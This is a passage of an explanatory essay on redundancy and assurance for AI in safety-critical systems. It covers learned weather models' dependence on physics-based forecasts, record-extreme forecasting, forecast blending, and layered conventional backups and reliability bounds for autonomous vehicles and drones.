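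In 2025, a change in IFS caused a fault in AIFS. AIFS Single repeatedly forecast rain at certain points, including one in the English Fens and one in southern Mongolia, even under high pressure and clear skies. The false rain was usually a millimetre or two a day but could reach 25. According to a presentation by ECMWF (2026), a new version of IFS had changed the soil moisture in the analyses, and AIFS had learned an unphysical link that led it to predict rain from wet soil. The two occur together in the training data because rain wets the soil. ECMWF corrected the IFS analyses and retrained AIFS with a hundredth of the previous weight on soil moisture. Rain forecast from a clear sky is easy to notice, but a subtler error of this kind might not be.

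Improvements to IFS can also make AIFS forecasts worse. The version of IFS introduced in May 2026 represents sea ice and the ocean better, but the existing AIFS models performed worse when they started from its analyses, so ECMWF had to replace them on the same day. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team retrained the models with five months of data from prototypes of the new IFS. Errors in near-surface temperature in parts of the Arctic were still about 30% larger than before when measured against the analyses, though the deterioration was less evident against observations. According to ECMWF's plans, it is highly probable that each future IFS upgrade will also require an AIFS upgrade.

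### Learning directly from observations

A learned system could avoid these problems by working from observations alone. On 3 November 2026, ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* introduced AI-DOP, a prototype of such a system that runs in real time. AI-DOP is a version of AIFS trained only on observations. It builds a starting state by stepping through the latest 30 hours of measurements in six-hour windows, then keeps stepping forward to produce the forecast without an IFS analysis.

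AI-DOP and IFS still use the same software to collect and pre-process observations, and they share many of the observations. A fault in that software or in a satellite could affect both systems. So far, AI-DOP uses only a limited part of the available data.

Other systems remove the dependence to different degrees. *HealDA* (2026) describes a network that estimates the current weather from observations but is trained to reproduce ERA5. It could keep working if IFS stopped, but it may have inherited errors from ERA5. *OCELOT* (2026) presents an American research prototype that doesn't use reanalysis as a training target and has useful skill at short range. ObsCast, the regional system in *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026), uses no physics-based model in training or operation. A learned channel can therefore be much more independent than AIFS,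 but the established learned models still depend on reanalysis.

### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Training data might limit a learned model most when the weather is more extreme than anything in them. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues tested this in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026, first posted in August 2025). They defined a record as a value beyond anything in ERA5 for the same place and calendar month between 1979 and 2017. Counting each grid cell and time separately, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land in 2020. They compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the high-resolution single forecast from IFS.

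In ordinary weather, most of the learned models did better than the physics-based HRES. For record-breaking events, HRES had smaller errors at almost every forecast length. The learned models predicted too few records and made them too mild, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme values in their training data, while physical equations have no such cap. The learned models also tended to fail on the same events, so one would have been a poor check on another. These results suggest that a physics-based forecast is most valuable during record-breaking weather, when errors in the learned forecast are most dangerous.

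Two studies from October 2026 challenge that conclusion. Wessel and colleagues argue that the comparison mixed two kinds of forecast. Developers train models like GraphCast to minimise squared error, which makes them forecast the average of the possible outcomes. If 34 and 40 degrees are equally likely, the forecast that minimises squared error is 37, 3 degrees too low whenever the temperature reaches 40. HRES calculates one possible course of the weather, so it can forecast the extreme.

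This explains why the learned models underestimate records, but not why HRES does better. In the example, a single run with no extra information would forecast 34 half the time and 40 half the time. On the days that reach 40, it would also be 3 degrees too low on average, and its root-mean-square error would be 4.2 degrees instead of 3. So HRES must have had another advantage.

The choice of reference data is probably part of the reason. Zhang and colleagues judged the learned models against ERA5 but HRES against the IFS analyses. When they also compared the models against a common reference, they used the IFS analyses. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) repeated the test for 2020 with each reference in turn. For forecasts two days ahead, HRES had the smallest errors on heat and cold records when judged against the IFS analyses, but all three learned models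 did better than HRES when judged against ERA5. On wind records, HRES had smaller errors than the learned models with either reference.

Both October studies also compared ensembles, which give a probability for each outcome instead of a single value. Wessel and colleagues tested two learned ensembles from Google, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, on heat records over land in 2022. They also tried a standard statistical correction of the IFS ensemble, which adjusts its average and spread at each location using past errors. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if a record occurred and 0 if not:

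| Ensemble | Records hotter than every run in the ensemble | Improvement in Brier score over IFS, three days ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IFS | 39–45% | – |
| IFS with statistical correction | 9–16% | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% |

The learned ensembles clearly did better than IFS. With the simple correction, IFS missed about as few records as the learned ensembles did, but it then forecast records about 1.4 times as often as they occurred.

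Measurements from 5,778 weather stations gave the same ranking but a smaller gap. In these data, 62–63% of records were hotter than every run in the IFS ensemble, compared with 50–52% for the learned ensembles. The benefit of redundancy depends on how often both kinds of ensemble miss the same record. Based on these percentages alone, that could be anywhere from about 12% to 50% of all station records.

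Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles on heat, cold and wind. Measured against ERA5, all four scored better than IFS for heat and cold records at every forecast length from two to ten days. For wind records, three scored better than IFS and one, a deliberately small model, scored worse. But an ensemble can also improve its score by giving a record little probability when none occurs. Such cases accounted for about 99% of the improvement in WeatherNext 2's heat forecasts two days ahead. When heat exceeded the old record by a wide margin, three of the four learned ensembles did worse than IFS, though there were only 28 such cases.

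Learned models do not generally fail at forecasting record heat. The physics-based system may still be better for wind and the most extreme heat, but both October ensemble comparisons cover only one year. According to Physics World, Zhang's team is now also testing probabilistic models.

### What a combined forecast gains

Weather services often blend several models' forecasts by taking a weighted average of their probabilities. *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues, 2026) measured what AIFS adds to a blend, using winter temperatures at 130 British sites. The study also used a third system, MOGREPS-UK, the Met Office's physics-based ensemble for the United Kingdom.

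Their error score compares the forecast probabilities with the actual temperature, and lower is better. For two models with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂,

score of the blend = *w*₁*S*₁ + *w*₂*S*₂ − *w*₁*w*₂*D*

where *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the models' own scores and *D* measures how much their forecasts differ. The more they disagree, the more the blend improves on the average of its members. Nobody has to find out which one is right.

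The formula also gives a rough idea of how correlated the models' errors are. Sop Nkuiate and colleagues gave the better model a weight of 80% and the other 20%. If the two are about equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of ρ, disagreement reduces the score by 0.32 × (1 − ρ). The last column follows from this:

| Blend | Reduction due to disagreement, two days ahead | Correlation of errors (calculated) |
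| --- | --- | --- |
| MOGREPS-UK and AIFS | 12% | 0.63 |
| MOGREPS-UK and IFS | 11% | 0.66 |
| IFS and AIFS | 9% | 0.72 |

AIFS and IFS use different methods, yet their errors seem more alike than those of two physics-based models from different organisations. Sop Nkuiate and colleagues attribute this to AIFS's training on ERA5, through which it learned from IFS. The differences in error correlation are small, and some correlation is inevitable because no model can predict every local fluctuation. Still, the result suggests that using a different method adds limited diversity when one model learns from the other's output. It also gives weather services a reason to develop systems like AI-DOP.

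The blends are useful despite these correlations. A blend of MOGREPS-UK and AIFS did better than either alone at every forecast length, and a blend of all three systems did best.

Forecasters can also combine the methods by using a learned forecast to guide a physics-based model. *WP-MIP* (2026), a comparison organised by the World Meteorological Organization, reports that such hybrids benefit from both components. But a hybrid merges the two forecasts into one, so a service that ran only the hybrid would have no second forecast to compare it with.

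### Disagreement when there is time to think

Disagreement between two systems is much easier to handle in weather forecasting than in a car, where a false alarm from one system can trigger the brakes. A forecaster who sees two conflicting forecasts for the weekend can examine the observations, wait for the next run, or publish a probability.

Even when someone has to act, they can often do so without choosing between the systems. Suppose a town can put up flood barriers for €10,000 and prevent €200,000 of damage if the river floods. Putting them up is worthwhile if the chance of a flood is above 5%. If the physics-based ensemble gives a chance of 0% and the learned one gives 16%, an equal blend gives 8%, so the town should put up the barriers. (The figures are invented.)

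Blending the two kinds of forecast could also have helped in London during the heatwave of July 2022. Wessel and colleagues found that, 36 hours ahead, every run of the physics-based IFS ensemble was too cool, while the learned ensembles still gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the eventual peak. A blend would have kept part of that probability.

This approach has limits. Evacuating a coast is expensive, and a flash flood warning may leave little time to compare forecasts. Averaging also can't correct an error in an analysis that both systems use.

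### The cost of keeping the physics-based system

ECMWF is keeping its physics-based model, IFS, for now, even as learned forecasts get better and need less computing. It describes its aim in *Newsletter No. 187* (2026) as "not to replace physically based modelling, but to combine strengths". Although dropping IFS would save supercomputer time, ECMWF is adapting it to graphics processors and planning further major versions. Zhang and colleagues likewise call it vital to fund and run both kinds of model in parallel.

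The correlation between the two models' errors, ρ, gives a rough idea of how long IFS would remain useful in a blend. With the best possible weights, a weaker model helps as long as the better model's typical error is more than ρ times the weaker model's. At a correlation of 0.72, IFS would stop helping once AIFS's errors were 28% smaller. They are now typically 5–15% smaller, so IFS should still improve a blend despite being less accurate. The threshold will vary with the place, season and quantity being forecast.

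A service could also weaken its physics-based channel without closing it, by running it less often or no longer improving it. The learned models' forecasts would get worse too, because most of these models start from the physics-based channel's analyses and train on its reanalyses. For now, this dependence is a strong practical reason to keep IFS running. Systems like AI-DOP could remove that reason, so research that makes the learned channel more independent may also make the physics-based one easier to cut.

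## Layered guards over a conventionally engineered backup

A car or a drone has to react in a fraction of a second and seldom has a second system as capable as its AI, whereas a weather service can run two complete forecasting systems and has hours to compare them. Bloomfield and Rushby propose building a safe system from unequal parts. A capable AI does the work, other components check it, and a simple backup, designed and verified by conventional methods, sits beneath them all. The safety argument rests mainly on the backup, while the AI determines how well the system performs and how often it needs the backup.

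The basic idea is older than today's AI. In *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications* (October 2000), Harper passed on other safety engineers' advice about what to do when a customer wants AI in a critical system: try to design the AI out; if the customer insists on it, interlock it with components that contain no AI; and if that can't be done, withdraw from the project.

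### Trusting the AI or trusting what surrounds it

Bloomfield and Rushby contrast two approaches. In the "trustworthiness perspective", developers try to show that the AI itself is safe, through careful training, internal guardrails, analysis and testing. In the "dependability perspective", they expect the AI to fail, so they rely on the components around it. Most projects fall somewhere between the two, depending on how much of the safety argument rests on the AI's own behaviour.

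Relying on the system around the AI is attractive because it requires so little of the AI itself. On Bloomfield and Rushby's scale, a failure rate of one in 1,000 requires weak assurance, one in a million modest assurance and one in a billion strong assurance. Ordinary testing can provide the weak assurance. A small conventional program can provide much of the rest, because people can understand it completely. A proof about an unchanged guard also remains valid when the network is retrained, even though the network's old test results become obsolete. Engineers have long taken much the same approach to bought-in software of uncertain quality.

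However, a guard prevents only the failures that someone anticipated, and for many AI tasks nobody can write the check. Interventions also disrupt operation, and a poor AI behind an excellent guard may be safe only because it keeps stopping. Direct analysis of a network can also succeed, as it partly did for aircraft collision avoidance, where a table supplied the right answers. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, look for ways to extend conventional assurance to autonomous systems. They recommend causal models of the system and its environment, which would support more rigorous claims that the safety requirements are complete. They expect such methods to somewhat reduce the gaps in assurance.

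Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) see merit in both approaches, but they think it is currently infeasible to understand a learned model well enough to rule out faults. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, they complain that as systems contain more AI, attention shifts from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", which they think is the wrong way round.

### Why a drone is easier to guard than a car

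A geofence, a virtual boundary that keeps a drone inside a permitted area, is one of the easiest limits to guard. The guard needs only the drone's position, its speed and a map of the boundary. If the drone flies at 15 metres per second, brakes at 5 metres per second squared and takes half a second to respond, and its position may be wrong by 5 metres, it needs 22.5 metres to brake, 7.5 for the delay and 5 for the position error. The guard must therefore act 35 metres before the boundary. Engineers can verify a program that does this arithmetic, however complicated the AI that plans the flight is. The drawback is that the drone can't use the strip of airspace just inside the boundary at full speed.

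The two channels can still fail together if the guard takes its position from the drone's own satellite receiver, because a broken receiver gives both the wrong position. A second receiver solves that problem, but jamming can block both receivers, so the guard also needs a rule for lost signals, such as landing at once. A geofence also doesn't protect people inside the permitted area.

For a car, the danger is mostly on the road ahead, and simple instruments describe it badly. Suppose a guard has only a radar that reports a large stationary metal object but not its height. The object could be a stalled lorry or a sign above the carriageway. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) proves the general rule for such cases. A guard has to make the same decision in all situations that produce the same observation, so a guard that never permits anything unsafe can give permission only if *every* one of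 those situations is safe. The radar guard must therefore brake for signs too. If the car passes 1,000 signs for each stalled lorry, the guard brakes 1,000 times for nothing. (Many car radars have made the opposite choice and disregard stationary objects at high speed.)

A camera could distinguish the sign from the lorry, but interpreting its images takes a learned model, so the guard would be as hard to assure as the AI it checks and would need a guard itself. Leaving AI out makes the guard's interventions crude. This dilemma is central to Bloomfield and Rushby's proposal. The lidar detector in Perception Simplex partly avoids it by using geometry to find obstacles, but most of what a driver needs to know can't be determined that way.

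### From an unguarded AI to several layers

Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight architectures and address the dilemma by using both kinds of guard. Guards near the AI may use learned perception. Simpler or more diverse components guard those, and the series ends in a conventionally engineered component.

Adding one part at a time shows what each layer contributes. Suppose a self-driving shuttle makes 100 dangerous errors over some period. Sixty are errors of perception and 40 are bad decisions based on a correct picture of the road, ten of which break a fixed limit on speed or area:

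| Protection around the AI | Dangerous errors that get through | Main remaining weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | Any error by the AI |
| Fixed limits, checked with ordinary instruments | 90 | Everything on the road |
| Also, conventional rules that check each manoeuvre against the AI's own list of objects | 60 | Objects missing from the list |
| Also, a separately trained perception system | 30 | Objects that both systems miss |
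| Also, a conventional obstacle detector that can stop the shuttle | 6 | Failures that don't involve a detectable obstacle |

The numbers are based on the assumptions that the fixed limits and the rules work perfectly, that the second perception system fails on half the inputs that the first fails on, and that the obstacle detector catches four-fifths of the remaining failures.

A system calculates its behaviour from a model of its surroundings, and in autonomous vehicles machine learning builds that model. Even excellent rules for manoeuvres can still allow errors, because they depend on the model. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby identify this dependence as the central difficulty.

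The second perception system helps with objects missing from that model, but nobody can show that it fails independently of the first. The last layer does not require the two systems to fail independently, provided that the conventional detector works when both are wrong.

### Reactor protection and the seventh architecture

Nuclear power stations are the model for these layers. A reactor's control system normally keeps temperature, pressure and flow within their limits. When it doesn't, a separate protection system shuts the reactor down. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes the two layers of protection at Sizewell B. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, partly because it tests its own hardware and manages its own redundancy, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software was fault-free. The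 secondary system is hard-wired, does much less and works without software. Either system can shut the reactor down on its own.

Better control reduces how often the protection has to act, and the protection limits the harm when control fails. Bloomfield and Rushby's seventh architecture applies this division to AI, with diverse learned perception supporting the main system and an assured conventional system as the backup. If one perception model misses a parked van but another detects it from 80 metres away, the car can slow down gently without the emergency brake. The learned layer can also keep the car out of harmless situations that would trigger a crude backup, such as passing too close to a wall, but it can't prevent the backup from reacting to a phantom obstacle.

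Suppose that a car with one perception model needs its backup once in 100 hours, and that using diverse models reduces this to once in 1,000 hours. If the backup fails on one in 10,000 of these demands, dangerous failures fall from one in a million hours to one in ten million. About 3,000 hours of driving without a demand are enough to support the figure of once in 1,000 hours with 95% confidence. Developers can run a test that long, but they could never test the perception models alone to one failure in ten million hours. They also don't have to guess how strongly the models' errors are correlated, since joint failures show up in the test as demands on the backup.

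*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a similar design for automated vehicles. Several different AI perception models run in parallel as the first level of protection. If they become unreliable, for example because the scene contains something absent from their training data, the vehicle switches to a simpler perception path that uses no AI.

The calculation may understate how often the backup fails, because the backup receives only the demands that all the learned models failed to handle, and these are likely to be harder than average. By Eckhardt and Lee's argument, a backup that fails once in 10,000 ordinary demands could fail far more often on these.

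### A channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way around this problem for backups that are simple enough. They consider two channels, either of which can bring the system to a safe state. Channel A is complex and fails on a random demand with probability *p*A. Channel B is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail however long it runs. Let *p*B be the probability that B is *not* perfect. Then

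P(both fail on a demand) ≤ *p*A × *p*B

Here *p*B is the chance that B contains any relevant fault at all, not the chance that it fails on a particular demand. This calculation therefore differs from the similar-looking multiplication that Knight and Leveson's experiment discredited.

The proof has two cases. If B is perfect, the system can't fail. If B is imperfect, the worst case is that it fails every time A does. The system therefore fails only if A fails *and* B is imperfect. Whether B contains a fault is settled before any demand arrives, and a difficult demand can't change that. So the two events are independent, even though failures of the two channels might not be, and their probabilities can be multiplied. With two ordinary channels, an assessor would also need the covariance of their difficulties, which is almost never available.

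The bound doesn't depend on how A works, so A can be a neural network, and developers need only test how often it fails. The bound also still applies after retraining, which can introduce regression faults. Developers need to measure *p*A again, but *p*B stays the same because B has not changed.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- B must be perfect with respect to the *safety properties* that matter. A program can meet its written specification and still be dangerous if the specification is wrong.
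- The two channels must share almost nothing. Littlewood and Rushby add a term *C* for causes that defeat both, such as a shared sensor or a misunderstanding of what the system must do.
- An assessor knows neither *p*A nor *p*B for certain, and doubts about one may be connected with doubts about the other. Littlewood and Rushby make *C* large enough to absorb this connection as well.

With *C*, the bound becomes approximately *C* + *p*A × *p*B. Littlewood and Rushby suggest 1 in 100,000 for *C*, 1 in 1,000 for *p*A and 1 in 100 for *p*B as plausible and conservative values. The total is about 2 in 100,000, half of it from *C*. If engineers improve both channels until *p*A and *p*B are 1 in 10,000, the product falls to 1 in 100 million, but the total is still about 1 in 100,000 because *C* has not changed. British nuclear guidance recommends that assessors never claim a probability below 1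 in 100,000 for common-cause faults.

Another method multiplies the claims and adds the doubts, which works even if the doubts are not independent. An assessor who is 95% sure that *p*A is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% sure that *p*B is too, can be 85% sure that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands.

Claiming that channel B is perfect is risky for a developer, because a single failure in testing disproves the claim, and Littlewood and Rushby insist on then replacing the whole channel. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues relax the requirement to a "quasi-perfect" channel, which may fail, but so rarely that the difference has no practical importance.

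### The failures outside the backup's reach

A perfect lidar program doesn't help if the AI runs a red light. The bound applies to a channel that could in principle rescue the system from any dangerous failure, and a partial channel can't. Coverage has to enter the formula. If *p* is the AI's probability of failure on demand, *c* the backup's coverage and *q* the probability that the backup is imperfect within its own task, a cautious estimate is

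P(system fails) = *p* × [(1 − *c*) + *c* × *q*]

The first term in the brackets is the share of failures that the backup can't catch. The second is the share it should catch but might not. With *p* = 0.0001, *q* = 0.01 and *c* = 0.8, the result is 0.0001 × (0.2 + 0.008), or about 21 failures in a million demands. The uncovered fifth accounts for 20 of the 21:

| Coverage *c* | Probability of imperfection *q* | Failures per million demands |
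| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 28 |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 21 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 |

Proving the backup perfect would prevent less than one failure per million demands, while raising its coverage from 80% to 90% would prevent about ten. Verification can reduce *q*, but *c* depends on how the AI fails in the world. To measure *c*, developers need a good sample of dangerous failures, but a good AI rarely produces enough of them. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the link between the property a sensor measures and the danger it indicates works better on some occasions than others, so it can be reliable but never perfect. For example, fog that blinds a lidar lowers *c* even if the lidar's program is flawless.

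### Backups for narrow conditions

A single backup that covers every situation has to be cautious enough for the worst of them. Bloomfield and Rushby's eighth architecture instead selects among several backups, each specialised for a narrow set of conditions. They call each set a micro-ODD, after the operational design domain (ODD), which is the engineering term for the conditions in which a system is meant to work. A backup for a dry motorway with a central barrier could assume that nothing approaches head-on and allow high speeds. A backup for a car park could assume low speeds and stop for anything within a few metres. Both have an easier task than a general backup, so they can be less crude and cover more failures.

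But the system then has to determine which conditions apply. A map, a clock and a rain sensor can identify some of them without AI. Roadworks, glare or a flooded lane are harder to recognise, and may require the kind of perception that the backup was supposed to avoid.

Bloomfield and colleagues tried a related arrangement on a radio-controlled model car in the TIGARS project. One network determined whether the car was on a straight or in a corner, and a network trained for that part of the track steered. In offline tests this was significantly better than a single network, although the first network sometimes chose the wrong steering network. The steering networks were learned models, but a system that switches to a conventional backup has the same selection problem.

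Suppose a general backup covers 80% of the AI's failures, while a specialised one covers 95% in its own conditions and 50% elsewhere. If the wrong specialised backup is selected 5% of the time, average coverage is about 93%, and the example's failure rate falls from 21 to about 8 per million. Specialised backups remain the better choice until a third of selections are wrong. The relevant error rate is the one measured *when the AI has failed*, which may be higher than the overall rate because strange conditions can cause both errors at once. A sensible design would default to the most restrictive backup when the conditions are unclear.

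Developers first have to write down the conditions in which the AI component may be used. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) does this for an object detector, following ISO 34503, a standard for describing operating conditions in a form people can read. The paper groups the conditions in which the detector worked reliably and excludes the groups in which it didn't. The vehicle must then monitor the conditions and stop using the detector in excluded ones. Monitoring is the hard part, and the paper leaves it to others.

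A limit on behaviour can sometimes replace a separate backup. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), which applies layered guards to agents built on language models, gives the example of a robot in a poorly lit corridor. The corridor is within the permitted conditions only below a certain speed, so the middle layer lets the robot continue with a speed limit. If the robot leaves the permitted conditions, the layer puts it into a state of minimal risk.

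### False alarms

The emergency brake in a car might check for obstacles ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour. If one check in a million raises a false alarm, the car brakes unnecessarily about once every 28 hours. When false alarms are dangerous, Littlewood and Rushby would want the probability that the guard could ever raise one to be around 1 in a million, unless testing shows that even a guard with this flaw would seldom do so. For missed failures, a guard already brings a large benefit if the probability that it could ever miss one is 1 in 1,000.

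A guard can also do harm while working as its designers intended. In May 1997, an American Airlines Airbus A300 went into a series of stalls. Its monitoring system treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as impossible, and therefore as a sign of a faulty data connection. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered an automatic reset that temporarily blanked the pilots' main displays as they tried to recover. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong solution, because no available measurement could distinguish the fault from a real emergency well enough.

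The usual remedy is to wait for confirmation. The TIGARS golf cart sometimes registered an object at a fixed, safe distance as too close, and a single brake command brought the cart to a complete stop. Bloomfield and colleagues proposed that it should react only to several commands in a row. If one reading in 100 were wrong at random, three wrong readings in a row would occur once in a million. At ten readings a second, waiting for two more delays braking by 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 15 metres per second travels 3 metres. That delay is worth accepting if the errors are random, but they may well not be, since the same object in the same light can produce the same error every time.

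A milder response often helps more, because the system can tolerate many more alarms if each one only slows the car or prompts a pilot to check the fuel. This is another argument for the seventh architecture, in which the learned guard responds mildly to most problems and reserves hard braking for the rest.

### Complexity and the arbiter

Each layer also adds a component that can fail. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves stress that complex systems often fail because components that all work as specified interact in unexpected ways.

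In February 2005, two engines stopped on an Airbus A340 flying over Europe from Hong Kong to London, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The crew landed in Amsterdam. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one with the better self-check result sent the commands. That computer had a fault that kept it from putting anything on the data bus, so its correct commands never reached the pumps. A separate, simpler device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby attribute the failure of both the main system and the simple monitor to the logic for determining which computer was healthier. The designers probably had the warning computer ignore the monitor to avoid false alarms.

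Accident investigators recommended letting the simple device always trigger its warning. More generally, an arbiter that passes on every alarm needs almost no logic, so it has little room for faults. An arbiter that has to assess each channel's credibility can become the most intricate part of the system. But the simple arbiter also passes on every false alarm, so it is practical only if an unnecessary response has minor consequences or the backup rarely raises false alarms.

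Layers also add expense and computing time. *SafeDSE* (Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki, 2026) examines where to place safety checks on a set of processors. A checker that runs on the same processor core as the program it checks can catch design faults but not a failure of the core. Moving the checker to another core adds communication, which may make the system miss its deadlines. On nine benchmark problems, the paper's program always found a workable design at the lowest cost by choosing the checks, their placement and the timing together. No fixed rule for choosing the type of check in advance did so every time. The objection that layers add complexity therefore has some force, though it applies less to a hard-wired shutdown circuit than to a fourth neural network.

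### Where stopping is not safe

The bound for a possibly perfect channel suits systems with a safe state. Even a reactor has only a partly safe state, because its fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown. At Fukushima in 2011, the reactors that were running shut down as designed, but three of them melted down after the tsunami cut the power for cooling.

For systems that have to keep running, Littlewood and Rushby analyse a different arrangement, in which a simple monitor watches one subsystem and raises an alarm when it becomes unsafe. The rest of the aircraft then ignores that subsystem. This turns a dangerous malfunction into a loss of function, which is acceptable if another subsystem can take over. Aircraft often have such a substitute because they already have several engines and several sources of air data. The Boeing 777 also has a backup flight controller.

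A simple backup is hard to design for a self-driving car on a motorway. Stopping in the lane is better than driving into a wall but may cause a crash from behind. To reach the hard shoulder, the backup must follow a lane and check for traffic, which again requires learned perception. Designers can reduce the problem by storing a path to the nearest stopping place and updating it while everything works. The backup then needs to drive unaided for only a few seconds, though it does not handle a vehicle that enters the path in that time.

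### What standards ask for

Runtime assurance is the general name for arrangements like Simplex, in which a monitor switches from an untrusted function to a trusted one. *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* (2025) outlines a version for telecommunications in which the monitor also returns control to the AI once the AI has recovered.

ASTM F3269 is the main aviation standard for this method. The 2017 edition covered unmanned aircraft, and the 2021 edition extended it to aircraft in general. Developers may leave the complex function unassured but must assure the monitor, the switch and the recovery functions. This requirement supports the dependability side of the argument.

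Guidelines for conventional aircraft systems allow a similar trade. Littlewood and Rushby explain that developers can build a system at Level A, the strictest level of assurance, from a main channel at the lower Level C and a monitor at Level A. Under IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, if programs with different safety levels run together, developers must bring all of them up to the highest level unless they can show that the programs are independent, according to Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki. By one expert estimate, moving up from the second of the standard's four levels to the third may double the cost of development. An AI that shares a processor with its guard could hardly meet the guard's level however much developers spent, so in practice they have to keep the two separate.

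Newer documents on AI draw on both approaches. ISO/IEC TR 5469, an advisory 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, describes supervision functions that keep an AI within safe limits, mechanisms that detect trouble and switch to another system, and redundancy with diverse models. Under ISO/PAS 8800, published the same year for road vehicles, developers are also expected to provide a safety argument about the AI itself. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, consider how critical-systems engineering could inform safety frameworks for the most advanced AI models.

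The closest thing in these standards to the coverage *c* is the diagnostic coverage in IEC 61508, the share of dangerous hardware failures that built-in checks detect. Engineers can estimate it from lists of the ways a component is known to fail, but nobody has such a list for a neural network.
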